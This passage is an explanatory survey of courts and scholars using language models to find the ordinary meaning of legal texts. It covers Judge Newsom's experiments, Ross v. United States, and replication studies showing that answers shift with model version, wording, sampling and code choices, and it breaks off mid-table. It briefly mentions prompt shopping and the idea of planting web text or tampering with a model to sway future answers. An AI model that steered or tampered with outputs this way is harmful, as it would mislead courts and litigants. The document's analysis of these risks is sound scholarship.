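Finally, he preferred models to the other empirical methods. He considered surveys wildly impractical for courts, and he cited the criticism of corpus linguistics that the people who compile a corpus have too much discretion over what goes into it. Thomas Lee, the judge who ran the search in *Rasabout*, and the linguist Jesse Egbert disagreed in *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They argue that corpus tools still have the advantage despite the features that Newsom praised, and partly because of them.

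Lee and Egbert have the better argument about discretion. Newsom himself noted that much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a vast sample of the web, and that companies refine it before use. Refining it also involves choosing what to include. The compilers of a corpus like COCA describe its contents and let others search them, while many model developers keep their training data secret.

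### His cautions

Newsom ranked hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements, among the most serious objections. He thought the danger was greater for questions with one specific answer than for questions about general meaning, and added that lawyers also misstate things, sometimes on purpose. However, a false statement about usage is harder to catch than an invented court case, which anyone can discover by looking up the citation. Checking a claim about how people use "landscaping" requires the corpus search or survey that the query was supposed to replace.

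He was also concerned about people whose speech never reaches the internet, especially in poor and rural communities. His example in *Snell* was "toboggan", which can mean a sled or, in the South and Midland of the United States, a knitted cap. When he asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, the answer included only the sled. Newsom considered this a reason to improve the training data and add more context to the question. He noted that dictionaries, which also depend on published writing, have a similar gap.

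A lawyer or judge might manipulate the results by trying different wordings or models until one gives the answer they want, which is called prompt shopping. Newsom replied that people can already shop for dictionary definitions, and that fully disclosing the research makes prompt shopping harder. Disclosure only helps, though, if it includes the failed attempts. A company might also plant text on the web to influence future models, or an AI developer involved in a lawsuit might tamper with its own product. Newsom thought this was unlikely to work because models train on so much text, usually up to a fixed date, and he suggested consulting several models as a precaution.

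The last danger was that courts would move toward automated judgment. Newsom insisted that no judge should mechanically apply a model's definition to the facts. He proposed using models' answers as evidence alongside dictionaries, grammar and the canons of interpretation.

He suggested that judges should try different prompts and report the range of results, and that they might also ask for the model's level of confidence or count how often it gives the same answer. For older texts, he wanted a way to restrict a query to language from the period when the text was written. This mattered little in Snell, where the policy dated from 2017, but it would matter for a statute of 1964 or a constitutional amendment of 1868.

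Newsom also came to think his trampoline question was probably a mistake. He concluded that models, like dictionaries, are best at explaining how people use a word, and that applying the word to particular facts is a different task. This leaves the decision to the judge, but it also makes the models much less useful to him. Snell and his insurer could have agreed on ChatGPT's general definition and still disagreed about the trampoline.

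### Thirty answers about a robbery

Newsom returned to the subject in September 2024, in a criminal case. Joseph Deleon asked a convenience-store cashier for cigarettes, handed over $10, and took out a handgun when the register opened. About a minute later he left with the cash and $40 worth of stamps. A counter stood between the two men, and nothing in the record indicates that Deleon touched the cashier. The federal Sentencing Guidelines add two levels to the seriousness score for a robbery if the robber "physically restrained" anyone to commit it. The trial judge added the two levels, which raised the score from 20 to 22, and sentenced Deleon to 51 months for the robbery and another 84 for the gun.

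In *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the increase because its precedents required it. Under those decisions, a robber physically restrains victims by leaving them no alternative but to comply. Yet all three judges thought the precedents were wrong and that the full court should reconsider them. Judge Rosenbaum reached that view by looking up "physically" and "restrained" separately in dictionaries, combining the definitions, and concluding that the restraint must act on the victim's body. A pointed gun frightens people into staying where they are, but in her view it doesn't bind or confine them.

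Newsom agreed, but noticed that no dictionary he knew of defined "physically restrained" as a whole phrase. Defining each word separately works well enough for that phrase, but not for "white noise", which isn't literally white. He thought that models might be especially useful for such phrases, because they learn from how people use phrases and don't need a dictionary entry.

Newsom asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" Its answer referred to limiting someone's movement with "physical force or some kind of device", such as handcuffs or straps. Claude, Anthropic's model, gave much the same answer. When he asked Claude again, the answer was shorter, had fewer examples and ended differently, but its substance was the same.

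This unsettled him, because a printed dictionary does not change between readings. He worried that a model that gave two answers might not be making a real prediction. So on August 9, 2024, he ran what he called a "mini-experiment". He put the question ten times each to the free versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, opening a new chat each time.

The thirty answers varied in length and phrasing but had what Newsom called a "common core". Every answer from ChatGPT and Claude mentioned physical force, physical means or physical barriers. Gemini's answers sometimes omitted those terms but gave examples such as holding, tying and locking up. A law clerk also ran the question through OpenAI's developer interface with the temperature set to zero. That answer came closest to the facts of the robbery because it contrasted physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological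 tactics".

Newsom gave two reasons for no longer worrying about the variation. The first was that developers build some randomness into chatbots because most users want variety, for instance when brainstorming. The second was that people's answers vary too. If he could stop every speaker of American English in the street and ask what "physically restrained" means, he would get many slightly different answers with a shared core, and that core would be the ordinary meaning. On this view, the small differences between a model's answers resemble the differences between people and make the model a more faithful guide to ordinary speech.

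The technical explanation is sound, but the analogy to asking people in the street is much weaker. Their answers would vary because the speakers differ, whereas ten answers from one model all come from the same set of probabilities. Changing the temperature setting can make the model's answers more or less varied without any change in how the public speaks. Repeating a query is a reasonable way to test whether a model's answer is stable, but it does not sample ten speakers. The agreement among three models adds only modest support if they learned from much of the same text.

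Newsom also did not ask the models whether pointing a gun at a cashier counts as physical restraint. He again preferred to ask about the general meaning, because that is what he looks up in a dictionary. The answers lean toward his reading, since most of them describe force or a device applied to the body. But a gun is a device, and one of Claude's answers included blocking a person's path. Judge Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeals courts that require something more physical than a pointed gun and a command, and four that, like her own court, do not. All of these courts could probably accept the models' definition, because they disagree about what it covers.

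### A dog in a hot car

ChatGPT had a different use in the D.C. Court of Appeals case *Ross v. United States* (2025). On September 4, 2023, Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car with all four windows open a few inches. It was 98 degrees Fahrenheit in Washington. By the time she returned about an hour and twenty minutes later, a passerby had called for help and firefighters had let the dog out. An animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine", but that a longer stay in the car "could definitely have been fatal". A trial judge convicted Ross of animal cruelty for failing to protect the dog from the weather.

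The appeals court reversed the conviction by two votes to one. Judge Shanker wrote for the majority that the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that the dog had shown signs of distress. The government argued that everyone knows what happens to a dog in a hot car. The majority answered that common sense can help a court draw inferences from evidence but is not a substitute for evidence. The court had followed the same approach in two earlier cases, when it overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside in the cold and when it held that jurors could not assume that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid in decent condition was worth at least $1,000.

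Judge Deahl, in dissent, thought the danger to Cinnamon was obvious. He tested this view by asking ChatGPT about her and the German shepherd. The majority replied in a footnote with its own question about the Dodge, and Deahl then asked two more.

| Who asked | What the question was about | ChatGPT's answer, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Deahl | Whether 80 minutes in a car at 98°F, with the windows slightly open, harms a dog | Yes, very harmful |
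| Deahl | Whether five hours outside at 25°F harms a German shepherd | It depends on health, coat, shelter and other factors |
| Majority | The 2012 price of a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 |
| Deahl | Whether such a car was worth over $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Likely, but certainty depends on mileage, condition and other factors |
| Deahl | Whether harm to the dog was likely "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Yes |

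Deahl thought the first two answers matched the law: the conviction over the German shepherd should be reversed because the harm was uncertain, and Ross's should be upheld. The majority used ChatGPT's answer about the car to show that it can sound sure of something the court had held to be unproven. Deahl then reworded the question and got an answer consistent with the earlier decision. Each side was able to get an answer about the same car that suited its argument, so the exchange is poor evidence for either.

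The dispute in *Ross* was over whether leaving the dog in that car would make her suffer, and whether people know this so well that a court needs no further proof. Nobody disputed what "protection from the weather" means. A model's answer may be useful on whether the dog would suffer, which is a question of fact, but it is almost no evidence of what people commonly believe, because models also supply facts that hardly anyone knows. Deahl made this point himself by asking ChatGPT for the forty-first element of the periodic table, which it correctly identified as niobium.

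Deahl and the majority therefore agreed that ChatGPT is not a good proxy for common knowledge, but they differed on whether it could still help. Deahl thought that a statement's truth is weak evidence that it is common knowledge, while its falsity is strong evidence that it is not. On this view, a judge can use ChatGPT like an encyclopedia, to check assumptions.

The majority gave examples of how such assumptions can go wrong. According to a U.S. Department of Energy website, the air under trees can be up to 25 degrees cooler than the air above nearby blacktop, so Ross's shaded car might have been at 73 degrees. The American Kennel Club advises that a thick double coat can keep a dog cool. The majority did not vouch for either source, since neither side had been able to challenge them at trial. Deahl replied that the video showed hardly any shade, and that nobody has ever opened a parked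 car on a hot day and felt a gust of cool air.

Deahl's first question also left out much of what made the case difficult, including the possible shade and the officer's view that Cinnamon looked fine after more than half an hour in the car. And ChatGPT's answer ended with advice never to leave a dog in a hot car. It makes sense to give safety advice when harm is only possible, but a criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt.

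Judge Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about the use of AI, but took no side on common knowledge. Howard's main concern was confidentiality. A judge who uploads briefs or draft reasoning to a service that trains on its users' data could reveal who is hearing a case, or how the court will rule, before either is public. The queries in *Ross* were too general to carry that risk. Howard approved of both colleagues' experiments because they had used the tool to think about the problem rather than to decide it.

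Of these three cases, *Ross* comes closest to the question of what a reasonable person would do, but even there no judge asked a model what a careful dog owner would have done.

### Meaning and understanding

Newsom described his proposal as modest, and early academic commentary was even more cautious. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) examined both of Newsom's concurrences and concluded that practical problems made widespread adoption undesirable for now. Miller still expected the practice to spread, and offered recommendations for judges who adopt it. According to Colorado Lawyer, ChatGPT 5.5 had replaced version 3.5 by June 2026, and lawyers had a better understanding of what the technology could and could not do.

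Even with a newer model, a judge must still decide what to ask it. *Meaning, Understanding, and Contextual Textualism*, a 2026 article by Newsom and Frederick, distinguishes a text's ordinary meaning from people's ordinary understanding of it. The two can differ, as in *Bostock*, where the majority relied on the meaning of the words and Kavanaugh's dissent relied on how people would understand the whole phrase.

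The distinction affects which question a judge puts to a chatbot. A judge who wants the meaning of "landscaping" can ask for a definition. Whether someone who bought Snell's policy would have expected it to cover a sunken trampoline is a question about understanding, and the answer depends on the rest of the policy, the application form and what the buyer knew. In his general queries in *Snell* and *Deleon*, Newsom asked for definitions, so the answers could not show how a policyholder would have read the contract, or whether most people would say that a robber who points a gun has physically restrained the cashier.

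## Does a model's answer hold when the question is reworded or rerun?

The thirty model answers Judge Newsom collected about physical restraint agreed in substance, but they were definitions, which opposing sides can often both accept. A court usually has to choose between two readings of a clause, so a small change in a model's answer can change who wins. Scholars have since repeated several experiments that asked models to make such a choice, using other wordings, models and settings, and the answer reversed in three prominent examples.

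Two of the three come from *Generative Interpretation*, an article on contract law that Newsom cited in both of his concurrences. Arbel and Hoffman (2024) start from the premise that a judge interpreting a contract is trying to predict what the parties would have said about the disputed words when they signed. Textualist judges make that prediction from the document and dictionaries, which is cheap but relies heavily on the judge's own sense of English. Contextualist judges also consider evidence about the negotiations and trade customs, which costs more and encourages each side to recall events in its own favor. Arbel and Hoffman propose giving a language model the contract and some of the surrounding evidence and asking it for the prediction, with the judge still deciding the case.

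### A prenup and a flood

Jennie and Mark Famiglio's prenuptial agreement required Mark to pay Jennie a sum that grew with the number of full years they had been married "at the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". Jennie filed for divorce after seven years, but she never served the papers and dropped the case. She filed again after ten. Seven years entitled her to $2.7 million and ten years to $4.2 million, so the outcome depended on whether "a Petition" meant the first one or the one that ended the marriage. In 2019 a Florida appeals court ruled for Mark, reasoning that when people attach a condition to an indefinite event, they mean the first occurrence. For example, golfers told to stop playing when a thunderstorm approaches should stop at the first storm.

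Arbel and Hoffman gave GPT-4 the agreement and asked whether the first or the second filing determines the number of years. Its answer supported Jennie. To show how strongly a model could favor one answer, they looked at the token probabilities in davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. Its answer began with "The", and for the next word it gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. Arbel and Hoffman thought that figures like these would give courts a better sense of what the words mean in ordinary English. They warned in a footnote against taking the numbers literally, since a sentence that starts "The first filing" could go on to say that the first filing does not control.

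The other case arose from Hurricane Katrina, when the levees in New Orleans broke and water destroyed much of the city. Many homeowners' policies excluded damage from "flood". The policyholders argued that the word might not cover water damage caused by people, in this case through negligence by the Army Corps of Engineers. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises and held that the word applies whatever the cause.

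Arbel and Hoffman asked no question at all in this experiment. They used embeddings, which are the long lists of numbers, or vectors, that models use to represent words and passages. Related passages tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and a standard measure of the difference between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For the two-number vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is about 0.29. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the distance is calculated the same way. Arbel and Hoffman used ten models to measure the distance from the insurance exclusion to a list of phrases about natural and man-made causes of damage. They added "police" and "tears of joy" as checks, because these unrelated terms should be far from the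 exclusion if the measure is sensible.

Neither the natural nor the man-made causes were clearly closer to the exclusion. Arbel and Hoffman called this "objective, cheap support" for the Fifth Circuit's reading, but added that judges must still decide how close is close enough. More fundamentally, the measure captures how related two phrases are, not whether one is an example of the other. As Arbel and Hoffman note, "fire" was nearer to the exclusion than "tears of joy", perhaps because people commonly insure against fire. A levee failure could likewise be close to the exclusion because people often discuss the two together.

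Arbel and Hoffman claim that generative interpretation is "good enough for many cases" that courts now decide by costlier and arguably less certain means. They do not claim that it finds the correct meaning, because in most contract cases nobody can establish what the parties really intended. By "good enough" they mean that it approximates what courts would decide, at a lower cost, and is fairly replicable and somewhat transparent. Replication is therefore a fair test of the proposal on its own terms.

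### Two thousand paraphrases

Arbel and Hoffman began testing the effect of rewording by having a machine write 20 paraphrases of the question in each of five scenarios. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, then expanded the set to 2,000 paraphrases per scenario, or 10,000 prompts in all. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), Choi found the models unreliable when the wording changed. The degree of unreliability varied with the model, how its developer had trained it and how the researcher turned its output into an answer.

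Choi's design changes how one should read a figure like 94.72%, which is precise for a single wording but doesn't show how the model would answer other wordings of the same question. Suppose the model gave Jennie's reading a probability of 95% on half of the paraphrases and 35% on the other half. The average would be 65%, a figure that no prompt produced, and a judge who tried one prompt would come away fairly confident of one reading or the other. If the probabilities instead ranged from 70% to 95%, the wording would affect the number, but the model would still favor Jennie's reading. A court would need to know how often rewording the question changes which reading the model favors, and a single probability can't show that.

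### When the model changes

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reran *Famiglio*, *Snell* and the Katrina experiment as part of a wider argument that using models this way is not legitimate. They chose Arbel and Hoffman's case studies because these were the most careful available and came with published code.

Grimmelmann and colleagues could not use davinci-003 because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so they used its recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and kept the other conditions the same. The new model gave "first" a probability of 54.16%, more than twice that of "second". The old model had favored "second" by more than 100 to 1. If a court had relied on the more probable word, a routine product update would have moved $1.5 million from Jennie to Mark.

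The three results don't show which model interprets "a Petition" best. The newer model's answer matches the Florida court's, but GPT-4, which was more capable than either of the others, had given an answer in Jennie's favor.

This instability complicates appeals. An appeals court can consult the same edition of a dictionary that the trial judge used, but it cannot query a model that the developer has shut down. The instability also causes problems for the parties, because contracts can last much longer than models. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties might agree in advance to have a court use a model to interpret their contract. A couple who put that in a prenup would have to name a particular version, and someone would have to keep it running for as long as the marriage lasted. An open model, whose files anyone can store, would make that possible, but the couple would still need a reason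 to choose that model over another.

### When the wording changes

Even with one model and one prompt, the token probability depends on how the answer begins. Grimmelmann and colleagues mapped the ways GPT-3.5 could answer the *Famiglio* question. There was a 52.5% chance that the answer would start with "The", and if it did, a 20.5% chance that the next word would be "date". In answers that used the phrase "the ___ filing", the blank was twice as likely to be "first" as "second", but in those that used "the date of the ___ filing", it was five times as likely to be "second" as "first".

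A researcher who reads the probabilities at one point in one of these sentences is therefore looking at only part of the model's answer. The chance that the answer as a whole names the second filing is a sum over all the possible openings:

P(second) = sum of P(opening) × P(second, given that opening)

Ignoring all other possible answers, suppose the model uses "the ___ filing" 80% of the time and "the date of the ___ filing" 20% of the time. The chance of "second" is then 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 5/6, or about 43%. If the model used the two phrases equally often, the chance would be about 58%, and the other side would win. For any one model and prompt, a straightforward solution is to generate many complete answers and count them.

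Arbel and Hoffman had suggested a quicker method, in which the model chooses from numbered options by replying with a single token. When Grimmelmann and colleagues rewrote the question as a choice between options A and B, GPT-3.5 almost always picked A, whether A was the first filing or the second. Anthropic's Claude 3 also favored A in most versions.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but they often declined to choose, and how often depended on which spouse had which name. About 80% of the answers were noncommittal with one assignment of names and about 50% with the names swapped, although the article contradicts itself about which assignment produced which figure. The effect is troubling either way. Lawyers can at least argue about how a question is worded, but a party's name should not affect what a contract means, and few judges would think to check whether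 it had.

### When chance changes the answer

Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions from *Snell* to ChatGPT-3.5 again. It answered that installing an in-ground trampoline "is not typically considered landscaping", whereas the version Newsom used had answered that it can be part of landscaping.

The reversal began with the model's definition in reply to the first question, which became part of the prompt for the second. If the definition's list of examples ended with "other features", the model was three times as likely to count the trampoline as landscaping as to exclude it. If the definition contained the words "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude the trampoline. These are only tendencies, since the definition that led to the "no" contained both phrases. No reader would think that either phrase changes what landscaping is, and chance partly determined which one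 appeared.

In court, two homeowners with identical policies could therefore ask the same question on the same day and get opposite answers. For the same reason, Newsom learned very little from his single trampoline query. In *Deleon*, he later repeated his query in new chats, which was much better because he could see how much the answers varied and no earlier answer could influence a later one.

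Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token, doesn't completely prevent answers from changing between runs. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in 500 disputes from real cases. With identical prompts and the temperature at zero, the models still sometimes changed their answers. Tiny differences in how a company's servers carry out the arithmetic can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and everything after that token may then change. These were hard questions about who should win a case, so the result doesn't show how often answers about ordinary meaning would change.

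Setting the temperature to zero also hides close calls. The model picks the most probable word every time, or nearly so, whether that word's probability is 51% or 99%, and the judge sees the same confident sentence either way.

### When the code changes

The Katrina experiment involved no chatbot, so random sampling and the phrasing of answers could not affect it, but it did require several technical decisions. Grimmelmann and colleagues varied two of them while keeping the same models, phrases and data.

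One choice was the starting point for measuring cosine distance, which compares directions from that point. Two towns may lie in nearly the same direction from a distant hill but in opposite directions from a village between them. Arbel and Hoffman used the usual neutral starting point. Grimmelmann and colleagues also tried measuring from the insurance exclusion itself.

The other decision was how to put ten models on a common scale. Arbel and Hoffman set each model's nearest phrase at 0 and its farthest at 1, and placed the others in proportion:

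scaled distance = (distance − nearest) / (farthest − nearest)

With this method, one extreme phrase can change the scaled distances of the others. Suppose a model places the nearest phrase, "heavy rainfall", at 0.20, "police" at 0.50 and the farthest phrase, "tears of joy", at 0.60. "Police" then gets a scaled distance of 0.75. Replacing "tears of joy" with a phrase at 0.90 would lower that figure to 0.43, even though "police" would still be at 0.50. Arbel and Hoffman's scale was especially vulnerable to this because they had included unrelated phrases as checks. Grimmelmann and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which gave them four versions of the experiment.

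| Measured from | Scaling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral point | Original | Natural and man-made causes mixed together |
| Neutral point | Simpler | The same pattern, but weaker |
| The exclusion | Original | Unrelated phrases fail the check |
| The exclusion | Simpler | Natural and man-made causes largely separate |

The first version supports the Fifth Circuit's view that the cause of a flood does not matter, while the last supports the policyholders. Grimmelmann and colleagues criticize Arbel and Hoffman for not acknowledging their choices, not for making unreasonable ones. That is slightly unfair, since a footnote in *Generative Interpretation* mentions that the distances were normalized and calls results from this method "fragile". But the footnote doesn't explain how the scaling worked or what would happen under another method. Arbel and Hoffman used ten models instead of one to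 make the result more reliable, but this could not help with the problem because they made the same two choices for all ten.

This may be the hardest instability for a court to deal with. A judge can read a prompt and notice that it is slanted, but very few judges, and few lawyers, could tell from a chart of distances that the starting point had determined the result. They would have to read the code or hire someone who could, which would reduce the savings that make the method attractive.

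The word "probability" refers to several different measures in this literature. In a case about a burglary policy, Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4 to state its confidence as a number, and it wrote "90%". In *Famiglio*, they read a token probability. Elsewhere they asked for ratings from 0 to 100, or counted how many of 20 wordings got a "yes". All of these can appear in a judicial opinion as percentages, but they are not interchangeable. A confidence figure that a model writes is itself predicted text, and models tend to produce certain numbers. When Grimmelmann and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete "Rating = __ / 100" without any context, about half of its answers were one of five numbers, most often 50 or 0. Arbel and Hoffman cite research showing that models are highly overconfident when asked to state their confidence.

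### What averaging can fix

Arbel and Hoffman's main answer to variation is to repeat the query, vary the prompt and compare several models. For random sampling, this works. If a model says "yes" in a share *p* of all possible runs, the typical error in an estimate from *n* runs is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, a sample of ten runs has a typical error of about 15 percentage points, so it could easily show a majority for "no". A thousand runs reduce the error to about 1.5 points. They cost little, and anyone with access to the same model can check them.

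Repeating one prompt does nothing about the choice of prompt, however. If a researcher tries *K* wordings and runs each of them *R* times, the variance of the overall average is

W/K + S/(K × R)

where W is the variance between wordings and S is the variance between runs of the same wording. Extra runs shrink only the second term. A judge who asks one question a thousand times has a very accurate measurement of that question, and W is as large as ever.

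More wordings would shrink both terms, as in Choi's study, but the formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample from some larger set. A public survey samples from the public, whereas there is no comparable set of proper ways to ask about a prenup. A machine-written list of 2,000 paraphrases reflects the phrasings that the machine tends to produce, and a list with more questions about "the filing" than about "the date of the filing" might produce a different average. The parties could agree on a list before anyone runs it; otherwise, any bias in the compiler's choice of wordings could carry over into the average.

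Averaging can also produce a steady but meaningless number. To offset a model's preference for option A, researchers can ask the question with the options in both orders and average the answers. A model that always picks A will then split exactly 50–50 on *Famiglio*. This looks like a finding that the agreement is ambiguous, but the answers contain no information about the agreement.

The choice of model, starting point and scale raises a different problem. Averaging the four Katrina results would not bring anyone closer to the meaning of "flood", because at least some of the four methods must be measuring the wrong thing. Someone has to choose a method and justify it on grounds other than liking the result. Grimmelmann and colleagues found no such justification in the work of Arbel and Hoffman or any other proponent.

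Averaging many ratings can give a precise number and still leave the legal question open. In *Trident Center v. Connecticut General Life Insurance* (1988), borrowers wanted to repay a $56 million loan early, although the note said that they "shall not have the right to prepay". Under California law, a court hears outside evidence of what the parties meant if the text is "reasonably susceptible" to one side's proposed reading. Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 to rate from 0 to 100 whether the note met that test, and ran the query 100 times on each model. The mean was about 41, which they took as rough agreement that the note did not allow early repayment. But the models had rated whether the borrowers' reading was reasonably possible, which is a much easier test to meet than whether it was the better reading. The 300 runs make the mean fairly precise, but nobody has established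 whether a rating of 41 is high enough for a court to hear the outside evidence.

In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2025) avoided sampling noise by extracting token probabilities from GPT-4 Turbo. He used them to test whether the model would classify legal texts as ambiguous or clear in the same way as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The model disagreed with the court in four of the eight cases. So small a sample is compatible with a true disagreement rate of anywhere from about 16% to 84%, and the court's own findings of ambiguity are disputable. Still, the result does not support the hope that reading the probabilities more exactly would bring the model into line with judges.

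### Prompt shopping

The remaining variation makes prompt shopping possible, the danger Newsom raised in *Snell* that someone will keep rewording a question until they get the answer they want. If a lawyer's preferred reading came up in only 20% of reasonable wordings, and the wordings were independent of one another, ten attempts would produce at least one favorable answer 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real paraphrases are not independent, so a lawyer might need more than ten, but can try several hundred in an afternoon.

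Newsom replied that people already shop for dictionary definitions, and Scher lists this among the weaknesses of dictionaries. But someone shopping for a definition can choose only from published ones, and an opponent can look up those that were rejected. Someone shopping for a prompt can easily write new wordings, and the failed attempts leave no public record. *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, concludes that models are too easy to manipulate, and too inconsistent, to be reliable evidence of ordinary meaning, and recommends corpus searches instead. Corpus searches can be abused in the same way, as Breyer's choice of search terms in *Muscarello* showed, but less so, because the searcher has to work with sentences that other people wrote for other purposes.

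Prompt shopping can happen in good faith. A judge who gets a surprising answer will probably suspect that the question was unclear and rephrase it, but has no reason to try again after getting the expected answer. The final answer will then tend to confirm what the judge already thought, even if the judge wanted an independent check. Someone can also deliberately word a prompt to steer the answer. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) study this deliberate framing in prompts for models that grade other texts, and compare it with the framing effect in psychology, where people judge the same facts differently depending on the presentation.

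### Compared with what?

Proponents can reasonably object that no existing method meets this standard. Arbel and Hoffman point to experiments in which both judges and lay people overestimated how many others would share their reading of a contract. The judges even overestimated how much other judges would agree with them. Courts also disagreed in the Katrina litigation about whether "flood" was ambiguous. A federal trial judge found it ambiguous and the Fifth Circuit found it clear, while in the state courts a Louisiana appeals court found it ambiguous and the state's supreme court reversed. The order of the options also affects people who answer surveys, though usually not so much that they ignore what the options say.

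This is the best of the replies, because a model only has to be more stable than the intuition or dictionary it would replace to be an improvement. Testing whether it is would require giving the same disputed clauses to a large group of judges and to several models, rewording the clauses for both, and comparing how often the answers change. The reruns by Grimmelmann and colleagues show that the published results were much less reliable than they looked. But they tested only models, so they don't show that a judge with four dictionaries would have done better.

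Newsom defended the variation in models' answers by arguing that people's answers vary too, but his defense depended on the common core he found in the answers in *Deleon*. In the reruns of *Snell* and *Famiglio*, the core of the answers changed.

Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's criticism and propose using a classifier, which sorts its input into fixed categories and does not write text. They report that their classifier, Arbitrus, gave perfectly consistent answers across all the wordings in a smaller version of Choi's test. However, they have a product to promote, and consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "the first filing" to every question would also pass.

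The other common reply is that newer models give more stable answers. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that more sophisticated models tend to agree on meaning, and GPT-4's lower sensitivity to the order of options is some evidence for this. But agreement between models is reassuring only if they agree for a relevant reason, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 agreed because both favored option A.

All the models in these experiments are now old. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable test of stability on ordinary-meaning questions with models released that year, so it is unknown whether current models would still change their answers on *Famiglio* or the trampoline. Research on other tasks is mixed. Some of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies seems to come from crude scoring of the answers. But when recent models compare two texts, they still often favor one because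 of its position, and a company's newest model is not always its most consistent. Cost hardly explains the lack of a legal test, since Grimmelmann and colleagues found that the code for the flood experiment took a few hours and about $50 to run.

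## Do models read legal texts as ordinary speakers do?

A model that gave the same answer to every wording of a question could still be wrong about how ordinary people read a text. To check, researchers need to compare its answers with people's answers to the same questions. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, tested a model against Tobia's survey, which asked people whether each of 25 things is a vehicle. Nearly everyone (97%) said yes to a truck, and only 5.5% said yes to crutches, but people agreed this strongly about few of the other things.

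### Asking GPT about vehicles

Engel and McAdams wanted to measure how much speakers disagree as well as what most of them think. If 51% of speakers count a bicycle as a vehicle and 49% do not, a model built to give the best answer might answer "yes" every time, and a court would not learn that the question was close. They therefore chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over the more accurate GPT-4, which they feared would suppress minority answers. They ran each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, so that the answers would vary in line with the model's probabilities, and used the share of "yes" answers to estimate the share of the public who would say yes.

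They tried four prompts. When the prompt just repeated the survey question, GPT always said yes to eleven of the things and no to three, so it drew far fewer distinctions than people did. It was also fairly confident that a wheelchair, a toy car and a drone are vehicles, while people were much more hesitant. Asking the model to define "vehicle" before classifying each thing did not help, and neither did telling it that 2,835 people had answered the question and asking what percentage had said yes. The results came much closer to the survey only when the model answered that last question with one of seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all", instead of a percentage.

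The successful prompt asked GPT to estimate how many people had said yes, rather than to answer the survey question itself. When GPT answered the question, the 100 runs stood in for 100 respondents. With an estimate, a single answer such as "about half of them" can describe a divided public, so variation between runs matters much less. That also weakens the reason for preferring GPT-3.5.

The bigger weakness is that Engel and McAdams could identify the best prompt only because they had the survey results. A judge interpreting a new word has no such results, and could easily choose one of the three prompts that failed. A stricter test would have tried the successful prompt on other words from Tobia's survey, such as "weapon" or "food". Engel and McAdams instead used it to explore how GPT's answers about vehicles changed with the rule's wording or purpose, and what "vehicle" meant in the 1950s,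 which the survey did not cover.

GPT might also have learned about the survey in training, and the prompt gave the exact number of participants, which could have helped it recall the results. But simple recall is not a very good explanation, because the model did badly when asked for the percentages themselves. The benchmark is also smaller than the survey's total of 2,835 participants. Tobia randomly divided them among four methods, and only one group answered without a dictionary or corpus evidence, so at most about 700 people gave the kind of answer that Engel and McAdams were trying to match.

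Kruse reports that GPT-4o, a later model, closely matched the same survey when it answered as 2,835 simulated people with a realistic demographic mix. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the overall spread of two sets of numbers, found no statistically significant difference from the human data (p = 0.915). That p-value is not the probability that the model is right, and the test can miss important differences. Suppose 90% of people call a bus a vehicle and 10% say the same of crutches, while a model reverses the two figures. A test that compares the two sets of figures without matching the objects would find them identical, because each set contains one 90 and one 10.

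### A test with 138 insurance claims

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 vignettes about insurance claims. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages the GPS device in his car, and the question is whether the policy covers it. The vignettes and human answers came from an earlier study, in which more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Each vignette received about 30 answers on average, and the majority view was "covered" in 84 of the 138.

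The researchers tested GPT-4 and 14 open models, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave each model every vignette with nine wordings of the question. They recorded the probabilities of answers such as "yes" and "no" as the first token, and counted the more probable one as the model's judgment.

All nine wordings produced the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a vignette. Coin flips would have produced about eight unanimous results, because the chance that nine flips all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 256.

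Some wordings produced inconsistent judgments much more often than others. The table, based on counts reported by Purushothama and colleagues, shows how often the judgment under each wording contradicted the majority of the same model's judgments on the same vignette.

| Wording | Contradicted the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
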